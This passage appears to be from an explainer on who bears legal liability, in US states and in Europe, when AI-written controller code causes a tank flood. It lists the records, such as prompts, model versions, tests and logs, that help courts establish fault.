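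Most states apply strict liability when one unit leaves the factory with a fault. A bad rule is a design defect, since every controller has it. In design defect cases, courts in many states ask whether a reasonable alternative design would have prevented the harm. The resident could point to the float switch, which is cheap and well known. In those states, the claim is closer to a negligence claim than a European one is, because it depends on what a sensible designer would have done.

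The manufacturer is again the most likely defendant. A component supplier is generally liable if its component was defective, or if it played a substantial part in integrating the component and the integration made the product defective. The resident could sue the operator for negligence over the ignored reminders, and many states would divide the damages according to each party's share of the fault. A claim against the model provider would raise much the same doubts as in Europe.

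### Records that help establish fault

After the flood, each company has a reason to blame another, and the finished code doesn't show who made the mistake. It would look the same whether the developer forgot to ask for a sensor check or the model left one out despite a clear request.

| Record | What it could show after the flood |
|---|---|
| Specification and prompts | Whether anyone asked the program to reject impossible readings |
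| Model name, version and settings | Whether the provider already knew of a fault in that version |
| Drafts and changes | Whether the model wrote a sensor check that someone later removed |
| Tests, including failures | Whether anyone tried a broken sensor, and what happened |
| Approvals | Who accepted the rule, and what evidence they saw |
| Checksum of the installed file | Whether the tank ran the approved version or a later repair |
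| Operating log | When the readings first became impossible |
| Maintenance record | Whether the operator received the reminders |

The developer has to save the prompts and drafts at the time, because it can't rely on recreating them later.

The records matter even in a European claim that doesn't depend on fault, because the companies still have to divide the cost between them. A court can also order a company to disclose relevant evidence once the resident has shown a plausible case. If the company doesn't, the court presumes the product was defective. The company can try to disprove this, but without records it would have little evidence.

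The developer should keep these records for a long time. Under the EU's Product Liability Directive, people can generally bring claims up to ten years after the product went on the market, or 25 years for injuries that are slow to appear. A frozen program might still be running unchanged by then, and its developer might have forgotten which model wrote it.
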